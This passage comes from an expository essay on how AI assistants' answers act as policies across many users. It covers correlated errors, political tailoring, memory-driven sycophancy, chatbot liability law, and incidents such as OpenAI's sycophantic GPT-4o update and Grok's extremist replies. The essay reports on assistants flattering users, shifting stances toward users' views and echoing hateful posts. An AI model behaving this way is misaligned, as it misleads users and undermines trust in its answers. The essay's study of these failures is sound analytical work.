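The model describes AI that edits messages between people. An assistant that gives many people the same slanted answer might also act like the invisible neighbor, particularly if those people repeat the answer to others, but Tsirtsis and colleagues didn't model this. Like Burn-Murdoch's simulation, the equation assumes that people move toward what they read, so the simulations can show how a bias would spread but not confirm that it does.

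### Answers as policies

At least one developer gives its model guidance in similar terms. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It recommends imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message. Because so many people send similar messages, Anthropic writes, Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like *policies* than individual choices". This is the idea behind the term response policy.

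Anthropic's guidance for Claude gives the example of 1,000 people asking which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or worried about safety, the information is easy to find, and the few who mean harm gain little, so Claude should probably explain what not to mix. For a sufficiently dangerous task, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse even if only one user in a million could misuse the help. In other cases, it would accept an answer even if most people asking had bad intentions, because they could do little damage with it.

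The exercise is also useful for ordinary questions. A doctor who opens with the warnings about a vaccine may frighten one patient, notice, and change her approach with the next. When a model opens with the warnings, its developer has in effect decided how a large number of conversations begin. At the rate in the earlier example, 5 of every 1,000 people with asthma would put off the appointment. But omitting the warnings could harm the few who have had a serious allergic reaction. A better policy might be to reassure people first and then ask whether they have ever had one.

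However, the exercise as Anthropic describes it mainly adds up the benefits and harms to the people asking and to anyone they might hurt. It could therefore miss the bank run. Of 1,000 customers who ask whether to move their savings, none does any damage by withdrawing, so cautious advice to take the money out looks harmless. The harm comes only when a great many customers follow it on the same day. A model would also have to consider what happens if everyone who gets this answer acts on it.

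Other parts of the constitution do address scale. Anthropic observes that Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and it wants Claude to avoid encouraging "a homogenization of views". Anthropic also discusses whether Claude should act on its own initiative, for instance after finding evidence of fraud. It warns that errors "can compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct, which is one of several reasons it gives for Claude to prefer conventional behavior, or raising a concern, over drastic steps.

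### Encyclopedias, textbooks and corrections

Millions of people have long relied on the same encyclopedias and textbooks, and few would call that a disaster. If a generation of medical students learns from one anatomy book, they all learn its errors, yet hardly anyone thinks each student would be better off with a different, slightly worse book. Anthropic makes the same comparison, holding that relying on an AI can be healthy, as relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia can be, provided that people's trust responds to how reliable the source is.

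Correct answers are correlated too. In the example with a shared flaw, there is about a ten in eleven chance that none of the bank's customers gets an alarming answer. With independent errors, about 10,000 of them get one every time. Anyone who counts the risk that a million people might all be wrong together should also count the far more common occasions when they are all right.

A shared error is also easier to find. If the flaw exists, an auditor who reads 100 answers to the bank question should see about 11 alarming ones. The developer can then fix the model for everyone. If the errors were independent, 100 answers would contain about one alarming reply, and correcting it would leave roughly 9,999 other customers with alarming replies. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring is easier to trace and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm than when they depend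 on many algorithms and the order of hiring.

This argument works well for errors that an auditor would recognize, but less well for the answer about asthma, which contains no false sentence. Finding the problem with that answer would take data on who missed an appointment. A textbook also has the advantage of being public. Teachers, students and rival publishers read the same page and can complain about it, whereas each person sees an assistant's answer alone and doesn't know that thousands of others got the same one.

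A company that can correct everyone's answers at once can also make them all worse, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Outsiders such as the supplement seller also need to influence only one system. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the same worry about hiring, where applicants may try to "game" a single algorithm. They point out that people can also game one of several algorithms, and that a system that averages many scores is harder to fool. An assistant that compares several unrelated sources before answering would have some of that protection, as long as the sources haven't copied from one another.

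## How similar the answers are, and what memory changes

The four views make different assumptions about how similar assistants' answers are. Matthews and Williams expect people with different politics to get much the same account of events, and the worry about bank runs and second opinions depends on many users being wrong in the same way. Li and colleagues' loop requires an assistant that tailors its replies to each person. Tests of current models find both similar and tailored answers. Which kind a user gets depends mostly on the type of question and on what the assistant knows about them.

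### Requests with many good answers

To measure how alike two texts are, researchers often turn each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score close to 0.

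*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as a request for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help. Each model answered every request 50 times. For 79% of the pairings of a model with a request, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

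Answers to two unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two answers to the same request score higher even when their ideas differ, because they share a subject and usually a length and tone. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original answers and compares pairs that met the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8. About 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request passed 0.8, even with a setting meant to add variety. Answers do converge, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

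People may also give similar answers. About 80% of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models compared it to a river, an image writers have used since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but did not use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. In another study, Wenger and Kenett found that models' responses on creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do (cited in Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*).

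Similar answers can make users' own work similar. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review that argues for chatbots with several voices, describes a brainstorming experiment. Each ChatGPT user's ideas were about as varied as those of someone using another creativity tool, but different ChatGPT users' ideas were more alike than those of the other tool's users, which none of them could have noticed from their own list.

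Changing the prompt's wording reduces repetition a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to write as a startling poet, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest wordings, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

### Wrong answers that match

For factual questions, the important thing is whether models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, looking only at questions that both models got wrong. In one collection, HELM, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the other, from the company Hugging Face, they matched 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

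Suppose the couple ask two assistants a question about a medicine, with four possible answers, and both assistants get it wrong. If the errors were random, the two wrong answers would differ two times in three, and the couple would at least know that something was wrong. At the HELM rate, the answers would differ two times in five.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that second opinions may not become more useful as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models tested answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

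Random guessing is a weak baseline here as well, because exam writers include wrong options that look right. Human candidates tend to choose the same ones, so some of the overlap would probably appear among people too. That matters for working out the cause, but it doesn't help the couple.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75 to the power of 20, or 0.3%. Part of the gap must come from models correctly agreeing on who was unsuited to the job. The rest would be the kind of repeated failure that Bommasani and colleagues warned about.

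### Political questions

On political questions, the same model may give different people different answers. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The simulated user mentioned a randomly assigned political view in small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took a position with everyone and shifted it toward the user's view. Google's Gemma refused to answer anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and other users almost never, and its answers did not shift toward the conservative users' views. Grok gave conservatives answers they would like and gave liberals centrist ones.

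Five of the six systems held the same position on climate change and Nazism whoever was asking. All six agreed with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they could adapt their answers to the user but did not do so on some subjects.

An average score would hide most of this. On a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), a system averages 5 if it gives liberals a 9 and conservatives a 1, if it gives everybody a balanced answer, or if it refuses to answer and its refusals are scored at the midpoint. Timoneda also compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version no longer accommodated liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives.

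The wording of a question can change an assistant's answer even when users don't state their politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on subjects such as immigration and gun control, swapping loaded terms in otherwise identical questions ("undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants"). The swap reversed which side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed ones. Answers can also depend on the language of the question. Timoneda cites research in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English.

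When the models got a short biography of the user before a survey question, the user's stated ideology affected their answers by far the most, while race, gender, age and education made little difference. On a five-point scale, answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues didn't measure how far feeds or other media adapt to people's politics, so they don't claim that assistants are more of an echo chamber than social media.

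### How memory reaches the model

In an experiment, a biography stands in for the memory that many assistants now have. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this memory works in three steps. Suppose a tenant spends an evening complaining to her assistant about a rent increase.

1. **Extraction.** A language model reads the conversation and writes short notes, such as "User rents a flat and thinks landlords overcharge." The system keeps the notes. It may drop the rest, including anything the assistant said in reply.
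2. **Retrieval.** Weeks later she asks a new question. The system searches the notes stored under her account for relevant ones, though some systems simply fetch them all.
3. **Insertion.** The software adds those notes to the text that goes to the model, often as a list above her question. The model then writes its answer from the whole text.

The notes can be very short. In one of the tests by Bensal and colleagues, the commercial system Mem0 added an average of 47 tokens, or roughly 35 words, per question.

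Memory notes don't change the model's weights. A note affects only the user it belongs to, and if the service deletes it, the model writes her next answer without it. Retraining changes the weights for everyone who uses that version, and deleting a line of text doesn't undo it.

The content of a note also matters. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested 13 models and found that some shift more when a user states an opinion, while others shift more when given an identity label. The notes "Thinks landlords overcharge" and "votes on the left" could therefore have different effects, depending on which company's assistant the tenant uses.

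### Does memory make assistants more agreeable?

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models answered with no history, with a student's full chat history, or with a memory profile condensed from it. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

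| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile had a larger effect than the much longer history it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect this was because an instruction to personalize was included with the profile. They also gave the models long conversations that had nothing to do with the student, and these alone raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. A model can therefore become more agreeable without learning anything about the person, so some of the effect is not tailoring.

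Students rated how well two models' explanations of government policies matched their own views. Having a student's chat history in the input made no significant difference by itself, but the match improved by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the model could work out the student's politics from that history.

Bensal and colleagues, who work at the AI company Writer, tested memory systems that developers can buy. They generated conversations in which a user holds a plausible misconception, then asked the model a question on which that misconception would lead it astray:

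sycophancy rate = right answers that switch to the user's mistaken one ÷ answers that were right with no history

On moral questions with a clear consensus, GPT-5.2's rate was 5.7% when it got the full transcript, and 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% with the three memory systems. Science and medicine questions were much safer, with the rate rising from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

The extraction step seems to cause most of the problem, because it saves the user's claim and loses the assistant's objection. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was 43.7% if the assistant had supported the user in the earlier conversation and 42.1% if it had pushed back. When the user admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. Keeping the assistant's side of the conversation, or storing a summary instead of snippets, substantially reduced the problem.

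Memory also corrected errors. When the user's stored belief was right and the model would have been wrong without it, the model switched to the right answer 72% to 87% of the time on moral questions and about 40% on science. Every conversation in the main test contained a misconception, so 41.2% isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Jain and colleagues couldn't test the memory features of commercial chatbots because companies disclose little about how those features work and don't offer them through the interface researchers use.

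Users want some tailoring. *PersistBench* (2026) reserves the term memory-induced sycophancy for questions that call for a neutral, factual answer whatever the user believes. By that standard, an assistant should use its memory of the sister's asthma when she asks about a vaccine, but it is sycophantic if it rates the risk higher because it remembers she is nervous about vaccines.

A different fear is that an assistant could use what it knows about people to change their minds. Ghosh and colleagues review research that attributes chatbots' persuasiveness largely to the quantity of facts and reasoning they produce, which they could also produce for a stranger. That is some reason to think personalization isn't essential to persuasion, though it doesn't show how much a profile would add. The experiments on memory suggest another effect, that the assistant moves toward the user's views.

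### One question, two answers, one policy

Suppose the tenant and a landlord both ask, "Should the city cap rents?" Score their views, and the answers they get, from 1 (strongly against a cap) to 5 (strongly for one). She is at 5 and he is at 1. A simple response policy would be

position of answer = b + k × (user's recorded view − 3)

Here b is the model's own leaning and k is how far it shifts toward the user. If nothing is recorded about the user, the second term is zero. The numbers below use invented values, b = 3.2 and k = 0.25, but the gap they produce is within the range that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured for liberals and conservatives.

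| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to the tenant | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Answer to the landlord | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Average | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Gap | 0 | 1.0 |

Without memory, a tenant and a landlord both read that rent caps protect current tenants but can discourage building. With memory, the tenant's answer opens with families forced out of their neighborhoods and doesn't mention building until its last paragraph, while the landlord's answer opens with building. Every sentence in both answers might be accurate.

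The two answers are now less alike, but b and k are the same for both users. The model follows one rule, which is to lean toward whoever is asking, and it would apply that rule to a million other people. People can share a policy without getting the same text, so a measurement of one can miss the other. Comparing the two answers would suggest that the assistant treats people differently, and averaging them would suggest that memory had changed nothing.

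### What happens to the four views

Personalization doesn't remove the danger of correlated harm. In the earlier example, a bank fails if more than 50,000 of its million customers withdraw their money in a day. Suppose 80,000 of them once told their assistant that they don't trust banks, and it agrees with them when the rumor starts. The bank still closes, even though the other 920,000 get a reassuring answer. The correlation in the variance formula comes from the shared policy and doesn't require the answers to match. Personalization also makes the flaw harder to find. An auditor who asks the question 100 times from a new account will get 100 reassuring answers, because a new account has no notes for the assistant to agree with.

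How well the convergence view holds depends mostly on the type of question. Timoneda's results on climate change suggest that most assistants will give a skeptic and an activist the same facts, which is much of what Matthews hoped for. The view is weaker on contested policy. If readers move a fifth of the way toward an answer, as Burn-Murdoch assumed, the tenant and the landlord would go from 4 points apart to 3.2 without memory and 3.4 with it, so memory would cancel a quarter of the convergence. Memory could do more harm than that, because the formula leaves out confidence. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues became surer of themselves when a model's answers endorsed them. The tenant and the landlord also each now have a better-written case for what they already thought.

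These findings lend the most support to the view that assistants repeat the harms of social media. That view depends on a loop in which an assistant carries a user's beliefs from one conversation to the next, and the tests show that some memory systems do this while losing the reasons to doubt those beliefs. However, the tests measured a model's answers when given a stored history, and none followed people for months to see whether their beliefs hardened. The loop also isn't inevitable, since GPT 5.1 didn't become significantly more agreeable when given a user's profile, and a user who changes her mind can change what the system stores.

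The hopeful view of pull delivery depends on the user's request, and memory makes it less clear what that request is. The tenant typed five words, but the model also responded to a note saved on an evening when she was angry. She may not know the note exists, and she didn't ask the model to consider it. She still chose the subject and the time, but she wouldn't if the service used the same notes to message her first.

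## Responsibility and correction when text is generated rather than selected

Suppose a health agency decides that the brother's fever video and the sister's answer about asthma are both putting people off a vaccine. The agency can act on the video, which has a web address, a view count and an author with an account name. If the agency reports it, the platform can delete it, label it, or rank it lower so that fewer people see it. The agency could also ask the woman who posted it to add how she felt a week later. Each of these steps changes one item without affecting the rest of the feed.

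The sister's answer is harder to correct. Deleting it would protect no one, because nobody else has read it and the next person with asthma will get newly written text. The company has to change what its model tends to write, by retraining it, editing the system instructions or filtering its output. Any of these can also alter answers that nobody complained about. An instruction to be more reassuring about vaccines might make the model play down a real allergy.

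Outsiders also can't look up how many people got a similar answer. The activist Robby Starbuck ran into this problem when he sued Google in Delaware, alleging that its AI products had falsely described him as a criminal. Google does not contend that the statements were true. According to *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026), a post about the July ruling on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Starbuck's evidence of mass exposure came from the AI. He alleges that it generated a statement that it had produced false claims about him for 2,843,917 unique users. Google replied that this statement was unreliable, which is plausible, since a language model doesn't ordinarily have access to other people's conversations. The judge let the suit proceed because she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favor at that stage. If the case had been about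 a Facebook post, the platform's records could have shown how many people saw it.

### Who asked and who wrote

A platform can defend itself over the fever video by pointing out that a stranger made it. The assistant's developer can't, because its own system wrote the answer the sister received, though it can point out that she asked the question. Both facts seem to affect the developer's responsibility, which is greater because its system wrote the answer and smaller because the sister requested it.

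Neither defense is complete. The platform picked that video for the brother, and the sister didn't ask for an answer that opens with the warnings. But the developer is less like a newspaper columnist than like a manufacturer whose machine makes a million slightly different copies of one design, because no employee saw the sentences before the sister did. American courts are now considering whether to treat an assistant's output as speech or as part of a product.

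### American law so far

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects online services from most lawsuits over information "provided by another information content provider". A service can still be liable for content it helped create. Under the traditional reading, platforms were nearly immune from liability for what their users post, including posts that an algorithm recommends.

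The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, broke with that reading in August 2024. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after copying a dangerous "challenge" video that TikTok recommended on her For You page, and her mother sued. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, Judge Shwartz (2024) relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court ruling from earlier that summer that treated a platform's curated feed as its own expression for free speech purposes. Shwartz concluded that the recommendation was also TikTok's own speech under Section 230, so the law didn't block the suit.

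In a footnote that bears directly on pull delivery, Shwartz explained that the court reached its conclusion because the recommendation did not depend on any specific input from the girl. Had she found the video by searching, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's content. The court left open whether Section 230 covers search results, but under its reasoning a user's request has some legal weight.

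Courts are split over *Anderson*. Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* reports that the Fourth and Ninth Circuits still treat recommendations as protected publishing, although two Ninth Circuit judges wrote in 2026 that *Anderson* was right. A federal trial court in Delaware has applied *Anderson* to Facebook's feed. In *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, the law professor Goldman objects that every service curates, if only by enforcing its rules, so the decision would leave Section 230 with nothing to protect.

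In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 social media addiction suits proceed without deciding whether Section 230 applies (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, explains that companies can't immediately appeal when a trial judge denies them immunity, and she criticizes the ruling because small services will also have to pay for long lawsuits. Meta is also asking a Los Angeles judge to throw out a verdict that it harmed a young woman's mental health. It argues that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

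That argument would be much harder to make about a chatbot. An interviewee told Fortune (2025) that Section 230 "almost certainly" does not cover AI-generated content, and noted that the chatbot company Character.AI had not even raised it as a defense. But no court has settled the matter. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) treats summaries and chatbot advice built from users' posts as an open question. In two cases about Meta's use of AI to improve advertisements, a federal court in California held that whether the company had contributed enough to lose its protection was a question of fact. An assistant that retrieves and paraphrases posts from a patients' forum raises the same difficulty, because part of its answer came from other people.

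*Garcia v. Character Technologies* went further than any other case on chatbot output. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a character on Character.AI. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but the Free Speech Center reported that she let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* calls that distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

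The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no appeals court will review her reasoning in that case unless it reopens. Other courts now face the product question. OpenAI faces suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, and Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports the company's argument that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, according to Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026).

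The free-speech group FIRE argues that developers who face lawsuits over their models' answers will restrict what the models can discuss. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* recalls two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after trusting a published guide. They sued the publisher and lost, because the court feared that liability would discourage people from writing about anything risky. If an assistant refused to discuss vaccines with anyone who mentioned asthma, its developer would be safer in court, but some patients who needed reassurance would get none.

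Private lawsuits are also poorly suited to aggregate harm. Take the million people with asthma who read the slightly alarming answer, and suppose that 10% of them would have put off the vaccine anyway. The answer raises that to 10.5%. If one of those who delayed then falls ill and sues, the chance that the answer caused her delay is

0.5 ÷ 10.5 = about 4.8%

A civil court normally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so she and each of the others would lose unless they had better evidence about their own decisions, even though the answer would have caused 5,000 delays. Governments can sue on behalf of the public, and Stanciuc reports that four states were due to face Meta in August 2026, demanding $1.4 trillion. A state making such a case against an assistant would still need evidence of the total harm.

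### Facebook, GPT-4o and Grok

Social media feeds and AI assistants have both gone wrong after their providers changed them. Examples include Facebook's 2018 ranking change, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and the public failures of xAI's Grok in May and July 2025.

| Event | What changed | Who could see the result | What exposed it | Time until reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Ranking favored comments, shares and contact between friends | About two billion monthly users | Internal research, then leaked documents in 2021 | Partial changes over several years |
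| GPT-4o, April 2025 | New combination of training signals | Many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users | User feedback and monitoring after release | About five days from the start of the rollout |
| Grok, May 2025 | System instructions | Readers on X | Strange replies in public | About a day |
| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions and related code | Readers on X | Hateful replies in public | 16 hours, according to xAI |

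In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favor "meaningful social interactions". In ranking posts, the company gave comments and shares much more weight than likes, and extra weight to exchanges between friends and family. It said the aim was to make people's time on Facebook better. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal documents in which Facebook's researchers warned that the new weights rewarded angry and divisive posts. Political parties in Europe had told the company that they were attacking opponents more often because those posts now did better.

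These documents record warnings and complaints but don't measure how much the change affected anyone's opinions. Field experiments on feed ranking have found small or mixed effects. The episode does show how slowly correction can go when the evidence stays inside a company. Facebook later reduced the influence of some of these signals for health and political posts, but it never went back to the old feed.

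OpenAI's failure had a similar cause, which the company describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the last stage of training, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

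In an invented example, a user describes a plan to quit his job tomorrow. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on main signal / user ratings | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Training favors the frank reply under the first set of weights and the flattering one under the second, although nobody has asked for flattery. Facebook and OpenAI both changed the weights in a score, but Facebook's score determined which existing posts people saw, while OpenAI's helped determine what its model would write in every later conversation.

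OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations of the model's abilities and behavior generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared a small group of users given the new version with everyone else, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and no evaluation measured it before launch. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because the evaluation and A/B test results were positive.

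The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and patterns of use. Flattery can improve all of these, as the trials by Cheng and colleagues suggest. OpenAI had in effect relied on users' approval both to train the model and to check it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system instructions late that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, which is an upper limit on exposure, since not all of them would have used the new model in those few days. A rollback also changes only future answers, so it would not reverse decisions people had already made, such as quitting a job because the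 assistant admired their plan.

OpenAI afterward promised to treat personality problems and similar issues as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements look good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users who noticed a difference therefore had no official announcement to check.

### Answers that become posts

Grok is an assistant that also posts in the feed on X. A user can tag it under a post and ask a question, and its reply appears as a public post. X can then rank that reply like any other and show it to people who did not ask the question.

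In May 2025 Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system instructions and said it would start publishing them. In July, after another change, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologized and said the faulty update had made Grok too likely to echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. This resembles sycophancy, except that Grok repeated users' views publicly, under its own name, to everyone reading the thread.

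Unlike the sister's answer, such a reply has an address and a view count, and X can delete or demote it. Researchers can also calculate its amplification, as they can for any other post. Strangers could see the same fault in Grok's replies to dozens of people, which probably helps explain why xAI acted within hours.

Responsibility is also easier to assign. Only the person who tagged Grok asked for a reply, so that request can't excuse X for showing the reply to a thousand others. By 2025 one company owned both X and Grok, so it could not blame a stranger for text its own model had written. Under *Anderson*, a court could also treat the ranking as the company's own speech. In a circuit that rejects *Anderson*, the company's authorship of the text would still count against it.

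Public replies also bring back an incentive to provoke outrageous output, which private answers mostly avoid. Someone who coaxes an outrageous sentence out of Grok gets a post that may attract thousands of likes. With ChatGPT, he would have to post a screenshot to get any attention for it. Screenshots of private chats can also be useful, and they helped make the GPT-4o problem widely known.

### Holdout groups and staggered releases

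Users could see from the replies that something was wrong with GPT-4o and Grok. Researchers have to compare groups of people to detect harm like that from the asthma answer, or a slow change in how people use an assistant.

Companies that run feeds often keep a holdout group, a random set of users who don't get a new feature for weeks or months. Any later difference between them and everyone else is probably an effect of the feature. How many people this takes depends on how small the effect is. For an outcome that each person either has or doesn't have, a common rule of thumb is

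people needed in each group = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the average share of people with the outcome and d is the difference between the groups. A study of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In the asthma example, p is about 0.10 and d is 0.005, so the company would need roughly 59,000 people with asthma in each group. A large provider could find that many.

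Holdout groups on feeds miss effects that spread from one user to another. After Facebook's 2018 change, a European party that posted more attacks posted them for everybody, including people in a holdout group. Both groups' feeds would have become nastier, and the comparison would have shown only part of the effect. Private answers have less of this problem, so a holdout group should work better for an assistant than for a feed, though it would still miss the effects of what users tell their friends.

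The bigger obstacle for assistants is measuring the outcome. OpenAI's A/B test was a small experiment of this kind, but it measured what users thought of the replies. It couldn't show whether they apologized to their sisters or turned up for vaccinations, because both happen outside the app. A company could survey both groups, although many people won't answer, or link its records to medical records, which would create a privacy problem.

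A staggered release gives a new version to some groups earlier than others. It allows a similar comparison without permanently withholding the update from anyone:

effect = change in the early group − change in the late group over the same days

Suppose the share of users who ask about quitting their jobs rises from 2.0% to 2.6% in the group that has the new model, and from 2.0% to 2.1% in the group still waiting for it. The estimated effect is 0.5 percentage points, because the 0.1-point rise would probably have happened anyway. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update, which is doubtful if they are in different countries. The method also misses anything that develops after the last group gets the update. OpenAI's rollout in April 2025 took two days, long enough to notice a sudden change in tone but far too short to see whether people grow dependent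 on flattery.

### Audits and private conversations

Outsiders can audit a feed by recording what volunteers see, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X. To audit an assistant, they usually send questions from test accounts. They can then learn how a model answers and how its answers change between versions, but not how many people ask a question, how they phrase it or what they do afterward. They will also miss faults that depend on the assistant's memory.

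Some researchers ask people to donate their chat logs instead. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such study, with donors from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which found that emotional use of ChatGPT grew over time. Donated logs contain real questions and answers, but people choose whether to donate, and those with the most embarrassing or troubling conversations may be the least willing.

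Only the provider has everyone's conversations, and it can use other models to study them without having employees read them. Anthropic's Clio, for instance, has a model summarize each conversation, groups similar summaries and shows analysts only groups that are large enough to protect individuals. Chatterji and colleagues used a simpler method, having a model sort messages into categories. These methods can cover a huge number of conversations, but they show only what people talk about, not what happens to them. Hiding small groups can also hide rare problems. For example, people with an enzyme disorder who get dangerous advice about a painkiller might never form a group large enough to display.

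The categories can mislead as well. Chatterji and colleagues reported that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues, and called that share fairly small. If it applied to the 2.6 billion messages users sent daily in June 2025, it would amount to about 49 million a day. The share doesn't measure how much those conversations matter to the people having them. The provider decides which figures to publish, and outsiders can't check them against the raw conversations.

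### What people post about ChatGPT

Dai and colleagues looked for signs of harm in 137,154 posts that 89,346 users made on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025. They used software to sort the posts into topics, without specifying the topics beforehand, and followed each topic's share of posts over time.

Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upward around May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues don't claim to have proved that GPT-4o caused the increases, partly because OpenAI released other features around the same time.

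They then asked whether anyone could have noticed sooner. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, compares a topic's recent frequency with its past frequency and raises an alert when there is strong evidence that

recent frequency > 1.05 × past frequency

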